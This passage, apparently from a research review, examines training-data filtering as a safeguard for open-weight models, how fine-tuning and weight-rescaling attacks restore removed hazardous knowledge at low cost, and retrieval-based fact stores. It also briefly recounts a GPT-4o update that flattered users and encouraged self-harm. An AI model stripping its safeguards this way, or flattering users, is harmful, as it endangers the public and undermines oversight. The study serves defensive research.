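Wallace and colleagues had seen signs of the same dependence a year earlier. When they trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, it improved little. Most of its failures were unrelated to security. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up too soon on a promising approach. Fixing those weaknesses to build a better programming assistant would also make the model better at hacking. This is what one would expect from the reconstruction argument, since in hacking a model can work things out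 from code and check its own attempts.

The case is weaker evidence about filtering in general, because Moonshot filtered late. It describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the model had presumably already learned from whatever security text was in K3's pretraining data. Rathi and Radford found that a filter loses most of its effect if it starts 40% of the way through training. Moonshot's figures therefore suggest that filtering only the last stages of training can't remove hacking ability from a model that programs well. A model that had never read about hacking might be worse at it, but no one has publicly trained a model of this size that way.

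Moonshot published the weights in the first week of November. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, then found Kimi K3.1 Pro the strongest open-weight model on the company's own security tests, and that the model refused no questions on safety grounds. The two government institutes don't appear to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, but their earlier assessment of Kimi K3 provides a baseline. K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In ExploitBench, it never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

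These tests show how capable the filtered model is, but they can't confirm that filtering lowered its score by 9.5 points, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered version. Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid releasing weights that go beyond the most capable existing systems, and on ExploitBench its model does remain well behind GPT-6 Astra. Other Chinese developers have taken similar steps. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model.

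### How broad a filter has to be

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided against filtering training data as a defence against chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei expected that a filter strong enough to help would have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. He doubted that the lower risk would be worth the loss to legitimate science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs.

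This may be compatible with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, although the two seem to clash. That experiment cut the model's above-chance score on weapons questions by a third without measurable harm elsewhere. A model that keeps two thirds of its advantage over guessing still knows most of what it knew, so a company that wants its model to be no help at all could reasonably call the effect small.

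Wei gave no figures. Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology experiment, replied that he would want to see more before changing his mind in either direction. He asked how much harmless knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages. He asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or had tried to repair the damage with further training on safe text. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

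The answers could change the conclusion. A blocklist with no replacement text would make filtering look more damaging than it needs to be. Testing with textbook questions could make filtering look more effective than it is, if a model fails the questions but can still help with the work. Without those details, Wei's post is useful mainly as a record of what a well-resourced company decided. That company could also rely on screening requests, so a publisher of open-weight models might reasonably decide differently on the same evidence.

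O'Brien also suggested reducing the loss to science that Wei describes by offering two models, as selective gradient masking would allow. The developer would release the filtered model to everyone, then train a copy of it on the removed text for registered scientists only. The loss would then fall mainly on researchers who couldn't or wouldn't register. This plan addresses the fourth step but not the third, since a general model that reasons well enough to rebuild the missing knowledge would still be a risk. O'Brien has since become more cautious, writing in autumn 2026 that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working as models improve.

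### Whether filtering makes a model worse in general

Filtering might also harm a model simply by leaving less text to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is often relevant to this question, but it studies quality filters, which remove pages developers consider poor, such as spam and garbled text. It doesn't test filters for hazardous subjects.

Mohri and colleagues applied five common quality filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The mildest filter kept about half the text and the strictest only 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on the raw sample and on each filtered version, for many passes over the same text, and measured how well the models predicted three collections of cleaner text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, training on most of the filtered versions gave better predictions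 than training on the raw sample. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw sample gave better predictions than all five filtered versions once training had gone on long enough.

The researchers repeated the comparison between raw text and one of the filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. The larger the sample, the more computation it took for raw text to outperform filtered text. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that this would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times what they estimate the largest current runs use, so quality filters remain worthwhile below that level.

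A simple mathematical model in the paper suggests why size matters. Suppose the data contain ρ separate patterns, ordered by their strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and the model has room for *r* of them:

lowest possible error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ

The sum covers the patterns that don't fit. A small model that uses some of its room on junk has less for useful patterns, but if *r* is at least ρ, everything fits and the junk does no harm. The derivation assumes that each pattern has its own kind of input, so that the model can keep them apart. Dangerous and harmless biology share much of their input, so the formula can't be used to predict how removing one affects the other.

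The amount of text that hazard filters remove seems unimportant at present. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed less than a tenth of its documents, while the strictest quality filter discards about 98% of the text. Damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects is a more serious problem.

If developers loosen their quality filters as computation grows, hazard filtering will become harder. Only 28.2% of the raw sample passed the English-language filter, so a hazard classifier would have to handle a lot of foreign-language and broken text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English.

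Large models can also learn from badly scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order to the training data, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. The researchers point out that a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still keeps "France" and "Paris" close together. By the same reasoning, a large model might still learn to associate the key terms of a hazardous passage if a filter breaks up the passage but leaves those terms near each other, though nobody has tested this with hazardous text.

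## How well the gap survives further training

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, including on the subject its developer filtered out, so the gap in its knowledge is only useful if it survives that training.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025, as Casper and colleagues recount, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can publish a screening program along with the weights, but users can leave it out. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, and users remove that too. According to Casper and colleagues, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models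 specifically to disable their safeguards.

### What tamper resistance measures

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training it takes to restore what a developer removed. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make doing so burdensome.

Researchers measure this cost in steps, tokens or compute. In one step, the model processes a batch of text and the training procedure adjusts the weights once. The three measures are related:

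tokens = steps × tokens per batch

compute = about 6 × parameters × tokens

The number of training steps means little without the batch size, and training on the same text takes ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large.

The amount of further training needed to restore the knowledge also depends on what researchers count as restored. Some train the filtered model until it predicts text about the target domain as well as an otherwise identical unfiltered model. Others test it on exam questions during training.

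### Suppressed and absent knowledge

A model that has unlearned the date of the Teton Dam's collapse may still have it in its weights, in which case further training only has to make it accessible again. A model that never saw the date has to learn it from a text that contains it.

One way to tell whether knowledge is absent from a model or only suppressed is to train the model on text unrelated to the subject, since any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights already. O'Brien and colleagues trained their biology models on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models with circuit breaking quickly regained the hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

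They applied circuit breaking by training small add-on matrices at six of the model's layers, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. Further training then only has to cancel the add-ons' effect, which helps explain the difference.

This weakness matters even when nobody intends harm, because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents and could restore hazardous knowledge without noticing. It also means that an attacker would not need specialised text.

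### Ten thousand steps of biology

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on the hazardous subject, using the 24,453 scientific papers they had used to build their filter. The training went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens in nearly 10,000 steps. They ran this attack four times on each model, adjusting all the weights in two runs and only small add-on matrices in the other two.

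They report that filtering resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training safeguards they tested. The attack also ended at about 10,000 steps. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the result to mean that the attack had restored the lost performance by then.

The filtered models were the most resistant to every kind of tampering except one, in which the researchers manipulated the models' internal activity directly instead of training them. That attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models test-taking tricks. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against this attack but made little or no difference against fine-tuning.

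Ten thousand steps is a lot for this field. Developers of post-training safeguards often report that their methods withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but Casper and colleagues know of none that lasted beyond several hundred steps when other researchers attacked it. The ten-thousand-step figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filter, so it deserves the same outside testing.

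The attack takes little compute in absolute terms. It used 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single H200, a processor for AI work, which would cost about $50.

### How filtering compares with RMU

Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a trained model so that text from the target domain produces internal activity resembling a random pattern, while other text produces much the same activity as before. They then trained every model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

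At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU, while loss masking took 3 times as many and token removal took 13 times as many. Before the further training, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but most of its error disappeared almost as soon as the training began. A model's performance at release is therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard will last.

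Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, whichever safeguard they had. This relative amount fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is much smaller than the factor of more than ten that O'Brien and colleagues report. The two teams filtered different subjects and compared filtering with different unlearning methods, but the difference in how they measured recovery probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but it often needs a particular fact to answer an exam question.

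### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, occasionally runs a training step in reverse on the removed medical pages. To test it, they measured recovery in the same way as Rathi and Radford. If a DETER model had only learned to avoid medical words, fine-tuning should restore its performance quickly, as it does after RMU.

In the largest model, with about a billion parameters, undoing DETER took 2.09 million tokens of further training on medical papers, compared with 0.10 million for document filtering alone and 0.23 million for token removal. Applying RMU to a model trained on filtered data raised the number of tokens needed only to 0.15 million. DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest.

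A side experiment by Glarou and Jaggi again shows that a model's performance at release can be misleading. Their training procedure keeps running averages of its recent adjustments, normally with separate averages for forward and reverse steps. In a 113-million-parameter model, sharing the averages made the reverse steps seem far more powerful, raising the error on medical papers by 10.99 instead of 0.47. Yet undoing the reverse steps took 1.62 times as many tokens as undoing filtering alone, compared with 1.66 times for separate averages. Nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

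The token counts look less impressive as numbers of papers. The papers in O'Brien and colleagues' attack averaged about 6,200 tokens:

0.10 million ÷ 6,200 = about 16 papers to undo document filtering

2.09 million ÷ 6,200 = about 337 papers to undo DETER

Sixteen papers can't contain all the medical knowledge that a filter removed. Training on them must mostly teach the model to write like a medical paper, or help it use what it learned about medicine from pages the filter missed. These figures therefore probably understate how much training it would take to restore the missing facts.

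Glarou and Jaggi also tracked how well the models predicted the correct answers to medical exam questions, and DETER's advantage was smaller on this measure. When they continued the attack on their two largest models, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end, but token removal caught up with it. They pretrained each model only once and used weaker suppression in the largest one, so the growth with model size needs confirmation. Even in the largest model, undoing DETER took only 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining.

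### Viral proteins

Developers of biological models already use filtering as a safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants). The developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Black and colleagues later fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored.

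Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on filtered data and matching models on unfiltered data. The broadest of their several filters removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but in models with 650 million parameters it raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

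The researchers then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, until these models predicted viral proteins as well as their unfiltered counterparts. The table gives the compute this took in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of operations. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Compute needed to undo the filter |
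|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs |

For the largest model, this costs $47 to $79 in computing time, or at most about 0.4% of the compute used in pretraining. The fine-tuning made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse at other proteins, but they lost much less than they regained.

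Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the compute needed to regain filtered knowledge could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. They also report that larger models needed more tokens to recover. These models learned faster from each step but had more to regain. The evidence for this is weaker at the top of the size range. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter one, which accounts for most or all of the difference in the compute they needed to recover, so the two may have needed about the same number of tokens.

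Maiwald and colleagues note that this trend contradicts Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models needed proportionally less fine-tuning. A difference in pretraining may partly explain the disagreement. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so any given amount of fine-tuning was smaller relative to those models' pretraining.

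When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins, it regained 63% of its lost ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved, so a gap remained. This differs from O'Brien and colleagues' result with Wikipedia articles, probably because viral and non-viral proteins have so much in common.

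### Whether missing information guarantees slow learning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model with no information about a subject does not always need a lot of training to learn it.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. In a mathematical setting where harmful and harmless training data are drawn independently and the filter removes all of the harmful data, the mutual information between the model's weights and the removed data is zero. The question is whether this guarantees that an attacker needs some minimum number of training steps to teach the model what was removed.

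A model with a single weight, *a*, shows that it doesn't. The input *x* is either +1 or −1, the correct output is *x* itself, and the model's output is *a* × *x*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The model's error and the slope of that error are:

error = ½ (*a* − 1)²

slope = *a* − 1, which is −1 at *a* = 0

Training moves the weight against the slope. With a step size of 1, the first step gives:

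new *a* = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

The model now answers every question correctly. It learned in one step because the input already contained the information it needed, and only the weight had to change. A filtered language model might similarly have most of what it needs to learn virology, such as general biology and practice in reading scientific papers.

The proof shows that mutual information alone cannot guarantee slow recovery. It doesn't show that filtered models usually learn fast, and Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can still slow an attack. Their measure covers only information about the particular data removed, so a model can score zero and still contain a lot of relevant knowledge.

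The example also involves a simple rule, which the model can learn from a single training example. Arbitrary facts such as dates are different, so if filtering is complete, an attacker still has to find the missing facts unless the model can work them out. But training the model on them may not take long.

Rosati and colleagues also tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues published. Two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. If an output depends on the product of two weights, for example, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged but changes the effect of the next training step. Rosati's team rescaled some of the models' weights in this way, then trained each version for 293 steps on the WMDP biology test. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

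| Model | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

When Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model's weights, it learned the training data as well as the unfiltered model did. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model look as resistant to tampering as a filtered one. They conclude at one point that the tamper resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is just an artefact of how the weights are scaled, but elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these particular runs.

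The narrower version is better supported. On held-out data, a better test of knowledge, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three runs this could be chance. The comparison also favours the filtered model, because only that model was rescaled for speed. An attacker would choose the fastest version of either. Training on a test for 293 steps is also a different and much shorter attack than training on scientific papers for nearly 10,000 steps.

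The experiment shows that slow learning doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge, since the unfiltered model began to learn slowly without losing any. It doesn't undermine O'Brien and colleagues' result with Wikipedia articles, because that result doesn't depend on how fast a model learns.

In the other comparisons, the reported amount of training needed applies only to the attacks that the researchers tried, and a better attack could need less. O'Brien and colleagues say this about their own tests.

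### The costs side by side

| Experiment | Safeguard | Measure of recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Document filtering | Biology exam questions | Resisted up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens |
| | Circuit breaking | Same | Less than a tenth as much |
| Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion | RMU | Predicting medical papers as well as the unfiltered model | Baseline for the next three rows |
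| | Document filtering | Same | 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU |
| | Loss masking | Same | 3 times as many |
| | Token removal | Same | 13 times as many |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Document filtering | Predicting medical papers as well as the unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| | Document filtering and RMU | Same | 0.15 million tokens |
| | Token removal | Same | 0.23 million tokens |
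| | DETER | Same | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Removal of viral proteins | Predicting viral proteins as well as the unfiltered model | Up to 1.4 billion tokens, or $47–79 |
| Rosati and colleagues, 6.9 billion | Document filtering, weights rescaled | Matching the unfiltered model on the training data | 293 steps |

The figures are comparable within an experiment but not between experiments. For example, undoing the protein filter took thousands of times as many tokens as undoing Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, but a model learns such different things from protein sequences and medical papers that this is weak evidence of which filter is better.

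In the language-model experiments, filtering usually lasted longer than unlearning, and the most durable methods acted on single tokens or suppressed the subject throughout pretraining. But all the attacks needed only modest compute, so the compute required would not be enough on its own to deter a determined attacker.

Finding the right text to train on may be harder, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this could become the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That sum includes the test questions, though, and the scientific papers in the collection already existed, so gathering similar papers might cost far less. Genuinely dangerous material would presumably be harder to find, and an attacker without expertise might be unable to tell whether it was correct. Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding protein data because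 most of it is public, and they suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data as well as filtering it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a lack of training data would hold attackers back.

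## Keeping facts in an external store

Filtering facts out of the training data withholds them from legitimate users as well as attackers. An external store, such as a database, can make up for some of this loss. Using one limits what the model itself knows only if the same facts are not also in the model's weights.

### How retrieval works

Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie was born, and the store holds the English Wikipedia. Retrieval then takes five steps:

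1. **Index.** Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the articles into passages and records what each is about. It may list the words in each passage, or use a small language model to turn the passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings.
2. **Query.** The program turns the user's question into the same form.
3. **Match.** It compares the query with the index and picks the passages that fit best.
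4. **Insertion.** It puts those passages into the model's context, next to the question.
5. **Answer.** The model generates an answer and can copy the date from the passage.

With vectors, a common measure of fit is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*q* · *k*) ÷ (length of *q* × length of *k*)

Here *q* is the query's vector and *k* is the passage's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

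This procedure is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) uses for comparison a typical version in which the program finds the four best 100-word passages by matching keywords.

Researchers have also built retrieval into training. REALM (2020), RETRO (2022) and Atlas (2023) trained language models with a search over a large text collection. Toolformer (2023) trained a model to decide when to call a search engine, a calculator or a calendar, using as training examples only the calls that helped it predict the text that followed.

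### Adding documents or moving facts

Most of these systems add a document collection to a model that already stores many facts in its weights. If a developer deletes the article on Marie Curie from the collection, the model can still give her date of birth.

Facts a model learned in pretraining can also override the ones it retrieves. Crespin and colleagues tested this by giving each of 400 entities in a database the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population. They then put the altered facts in the context of Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters, and asked it questions about them. The model gave the altered answer 87.3% of the time overall, but only 77.8% for the most popular quarter of the entities, which it presumably knew best from pretraining.

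Some recent systems deliberately keep the facts stored in the model's weights. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) freezes the original model's weights and lets a developer add new facts to a separate store without further training, which is convenient for updating the model.

Other models are designed to keep facts out of the weights from the start of pretraining and put them in the store instead. Deleting a record should then remove the fact.

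### Training a model to look facts up

The clearest example is the LMLM, which Zhao and colleagues at Cornell University introduced in May 2025. The abbreviation stands for Large Memory Language Model in that paper and Limited Memory Language Model in later work. "Large" presumably refers to the database and "limited" to the weights.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish common from specific knowledge. Common knowledge, such as the fact that a person has a mother and a place of birth, helps a model understand text about anyone. Specific knowledge, such as the name of Napoleon's mother, is useful in few other contexts and takes up room in the weights. An LMLM should store common knowledge in its weights and look up specific knowledge.

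To train one, the researchers first rewrote the training text. A program can store a simple fact as a record with three parts: an entity, a relation and a value. Marie Curie's date of birth becomes:

(Marie Curie, Birth Date) → 7 November 1867

The original sentence is "Marie Curie was born on 7 November 1867." The rewritten version inserts a lookup and its result just before the date. The table lists the pieces in order and shows which ones the model has to predict in training.

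| Piece of the rewritten sentence | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|
| "Marie Curie was born on" | Yes |
| A marker that opens the lookup | Yes |
| "Marie Curie" (the entity) | Yes |
| A separator | Yes |
| "Birth Date" (the relation) | Yes |
| A marker that requests the value | Yes |
| "7 November 1867" (the returned value) | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | No |
| "7 November 1867." (the original text) | Yes |

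This applies loss masking to specific facts instead of a whole subject. The model is never trained to produce the returned date, so training does little to make it memorize the date. It is trained to produce the date in the last row, but by then the date is in its context, and copying it is easier than recalling it. The model also learns to generate the query, which requires only the name and the kind of fact that should come next.

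The researchers needed these annotations for about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o annotate a small sample, removed the tenth of the lookups whose entity or relation was hardest to predict from the preceding text, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B to annotate the rest. They removed those lookups because GPT-4o could see the whole passage while annotating, so it sometimes inserted a lookup that a model reading from left to right could not anticipate.

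The resulting database had 54.6 million records. When the trained model generates a lookup, a program pauses the model, finds the record whose vector is most similar to the query's, and inserts its value. If no record has a similarity of at least 0.6, the program inserts the word "unknown".

### What the lookups achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs with between 124 million and 382 million parameters, and compared them with ordinary models of the same design trained on the same text without lookups. With real lookups, the LMLMs' perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text was on average 1.98 points lower than the ordinary models'. The researchers fixed where the lookups occurred in this test, so the LMLMs had to generate only the queries. On five tests of language understanding, the LMLMs did about as well as the ordinary models.

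They also ran two tests of factual knowledge. FactScore measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes statements that are missing a fact, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 176 million | 10.1 | 46.3 |
| LMLM | 176 million | 30.6 | 54.1 |
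| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 |

The 382-million-parameter LMLM scored close to Llama 2, which is 18 times as large. But Llama 2 had to answer from its weights, and it trained on general web text while the LMLM trained only on Wikipedia. The researchers also raised the probability of lookups in the biography test and forced one in T-REx, so the scores don't show how often the model would have used lookups without this intervention.

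Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary retrieval by giving a 355-million-parameter model four Wikipedia passages with each question. It scored 75.8% on T-REx, compared with 58.7% for an LMLM of the same size. The LMLM did better on biographies, scoring 23.9 against 20.1. Given these mixed results, control over what the model knows is a stronger argument for LMLMs than accuracy.

### Deleting a record

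If the developer deletes the record of Marie Curie's date of birth, the model still generates the same lookup because its weights haven't changed, and the program searches for the best remaining match. Ideally it finds none and returns "unknown". Zhao and colleagues did not train the model to handle this reply, so it may report that the date is unknown or make one up. The program might instead find a record similar enough to pass the threshold, such as Pierre Curie's date of birth, and the model would copy the wrong date.

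The developer must also find every copy of the fact. The database has 8.5 million different relations because nothing restricted how the annotating model worded them. One article may have produced a record under "Birth Date" and another under "Date of Birth", and a record may list Curie as "Maria Skłodowska", her name before she married. Finding every document that mentions a fact poses the same problem, but the database is easier to check because the developer can repeat the lookup and see what it returns.

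The researchers tested deletion with TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The task is to make a model forget 5% of this material. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between it and a model that never trained on that 5%. The LMLM passed as soon as the researchers deleted the relevant records, and its other abilities did not suffer. NPO, an unlearning method that retrains the weights, made the model worse at other tasks.

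The result shows that deletion can work under favourable conditions. The authors in TOFU are fictional, so no facts about them were in the model's weights beforehand, and GPT-4o had annotated all 4,000 answers. For this test, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model with about a billion parameters to use lookups, rather than pretraining an LMLM. The same procedure would not remove what that model knows about Marie Curie, because her biography was presumably in its pretraining data. TOFU also doesn't measure how quickly someone could teach the model the deleted facts again.

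### Replacing written queries with learned ones

The first LMLMs require facts to fit a rigid format, and a lookup fails if the model words the query badly. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), by several of the same researchers, addresses both problems. The "CO" stands for "continuous". A Co-LMLM generates a single marker where a fact should go. The program uses the model's internal activity at that marker, a vector, directly as the query, then inserts the best-matching text from the store.

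In training, each fact in the text comes with a question that it answers. The sentence about Marie Curie would come with "When was Marie Curie born?" The training procedure pulls the vector at the marker towards the vector of its own question and pushes it away from the other questions in the batch, by raising this quantity:

match = exp(*s*₁) ÷ (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Each score *s* is the similarity between the marker's vector and one question's vector, multiplied by a constant. The right question's score is *s*₁. If a batch has three questions and the right one scores 4 while the others score 2 and 0, the match is 54.6 ÷ 63.0, or 0.87. As in the first LMLMs, the loss excludes the fact itself.

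After training, Feldman and colleagues ran the model over the text again and stored its vector at every marker together with the fact that followed. Two sentences in which Marie Curie's date of birth comes next should produce similar vectors even if they share few words. The store built from Wikipedia had about 240 million entries. The store for an LMLM with written queries, trained by the same researchers on the same text, had 145 million.

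The table gives scores for models with 360 million parameters. TriviaQA covers general trivia, PopQA covers obscure entities, and SimpleQA consists of deliberately difficult factual questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM with written queries | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
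| Co-LMLM without its store | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

The learned queries clearly helped on every test except T-REx. Perplexity on Simple English Wikipedia articles fell from 14.0 for the ordinary model to 10.5 for the Co-LMLM. A version trained on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, which Feldman and colleagues describe as similar to GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. SimpleQA is meant to test stored knowledge, but this small model could look answers up, while the large models had to rely on what they learned in training.

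Learned queries are harder to inspect. In the first LMLMs, an auditor can read the model's query, such as "Marie Curie, Birth Date". In a Co-LMLM, the query is a list of numbers, though the auditor can still read what came back and which document it came from. The vectors also depend on the model's weights, so fine-tuning the model may make its store out of date. Feldman and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

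### Connecting a model to an existing database

The Cornell models' database comes from their own training text. Many organisations already have a database, such as a catalogue of drugs, and want a model to use it. KARLA, which Crespin and colleagues presented in June 2026, is designed for this case. It fine-tunes a finished model to query the database.

Crespin and colleagues used YAGO, an encyclopedic database of 109 million facts, and PrimeKG, a biomedical database of 4 million. They had GPT-5 mini write short encyclopedia-style paragraphs from samples of the facts, with a lookup wherever a fact appeared. They needed about 37,000 paragraphs for YAGO and 10,000 for PrimeKG. Each relation, such as "population", has its own token, so the model cannot request a relation that the database lacks. A second program matches each name to a database entry before and during generation.

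KARLA raised the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 16.4% to 78.6% on PopQA questions about obscure entities. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored 27.3%. The researchers had replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles, so accuracy would probably be lower with real users. On biographies, the paper's table shows KARLA scoring slightly lower than ordinary retrieval at three of the four model sizes, although the researchers claim that it did better.

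KARLA's advantage is clearer when facts change. With the swapped facts described earlier, it gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, and it did about as well on famous entities as on obscure ones. Models that learned the new facts by fine-tuning needed hundreds of training steps.

KARLA does not remove what the underlying model learned in pretraining, however. Crespin and colleagues taught the model to use that knowledge when a lookup fails, by replacing a tenth of the lookup results in training with a failure marker. When they emptied the database, the 4-billion-parameter model still answered 24.7% of the PopQA questions, about the same as before the fine-tuning. This fallback suits a company that wants current answers, but if a developer deleted a record to hide a fact, the model would still answer from memory. To hide the fact, the developer would have to start from a model that had never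 stored it.

### Why looking up scales better than memorising

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* that a model's number of parameters limits how many facts it can memorise in its weights, but not how many it can look up.

A counting argument shows where the first limit comes from. Suppose there are *F* independent facts, each with *V* possible values. Together they can take *V* to the power of *F* different forms. A model with *P* parameters of *b* bits each has 2 to the power of *bP* possible settings, and it needs a different setting for each form if it is to recall every fact correctly:

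2^(*bP*) ≥ *V*^*F*, so *P* ≥ *F* × log₂ *V* ÷ *b*

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures of 7.6 bits per birth city and 2 bits per parameter, a model needs 3.8 million parameters to store the birth cities of a million people and 3.8 billion for a billion people.

The same arithmetic explains why the small LMLMs benefited so much. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 382 million parameters could store 764 million bits. Even if it stored nothing else, it would have 14 bits for each of the 54.6 million records, fewer than the 16 or so needed for a birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data.

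A model that looks up facts about people only has to recognise which attribute the question is about, copy the person's name into a query, and copy the result into the answer. These operations are the same for a thousand people as for a billion. Houliston and colleagues construct a model that does this, and its size doesn't depend on the number of people.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

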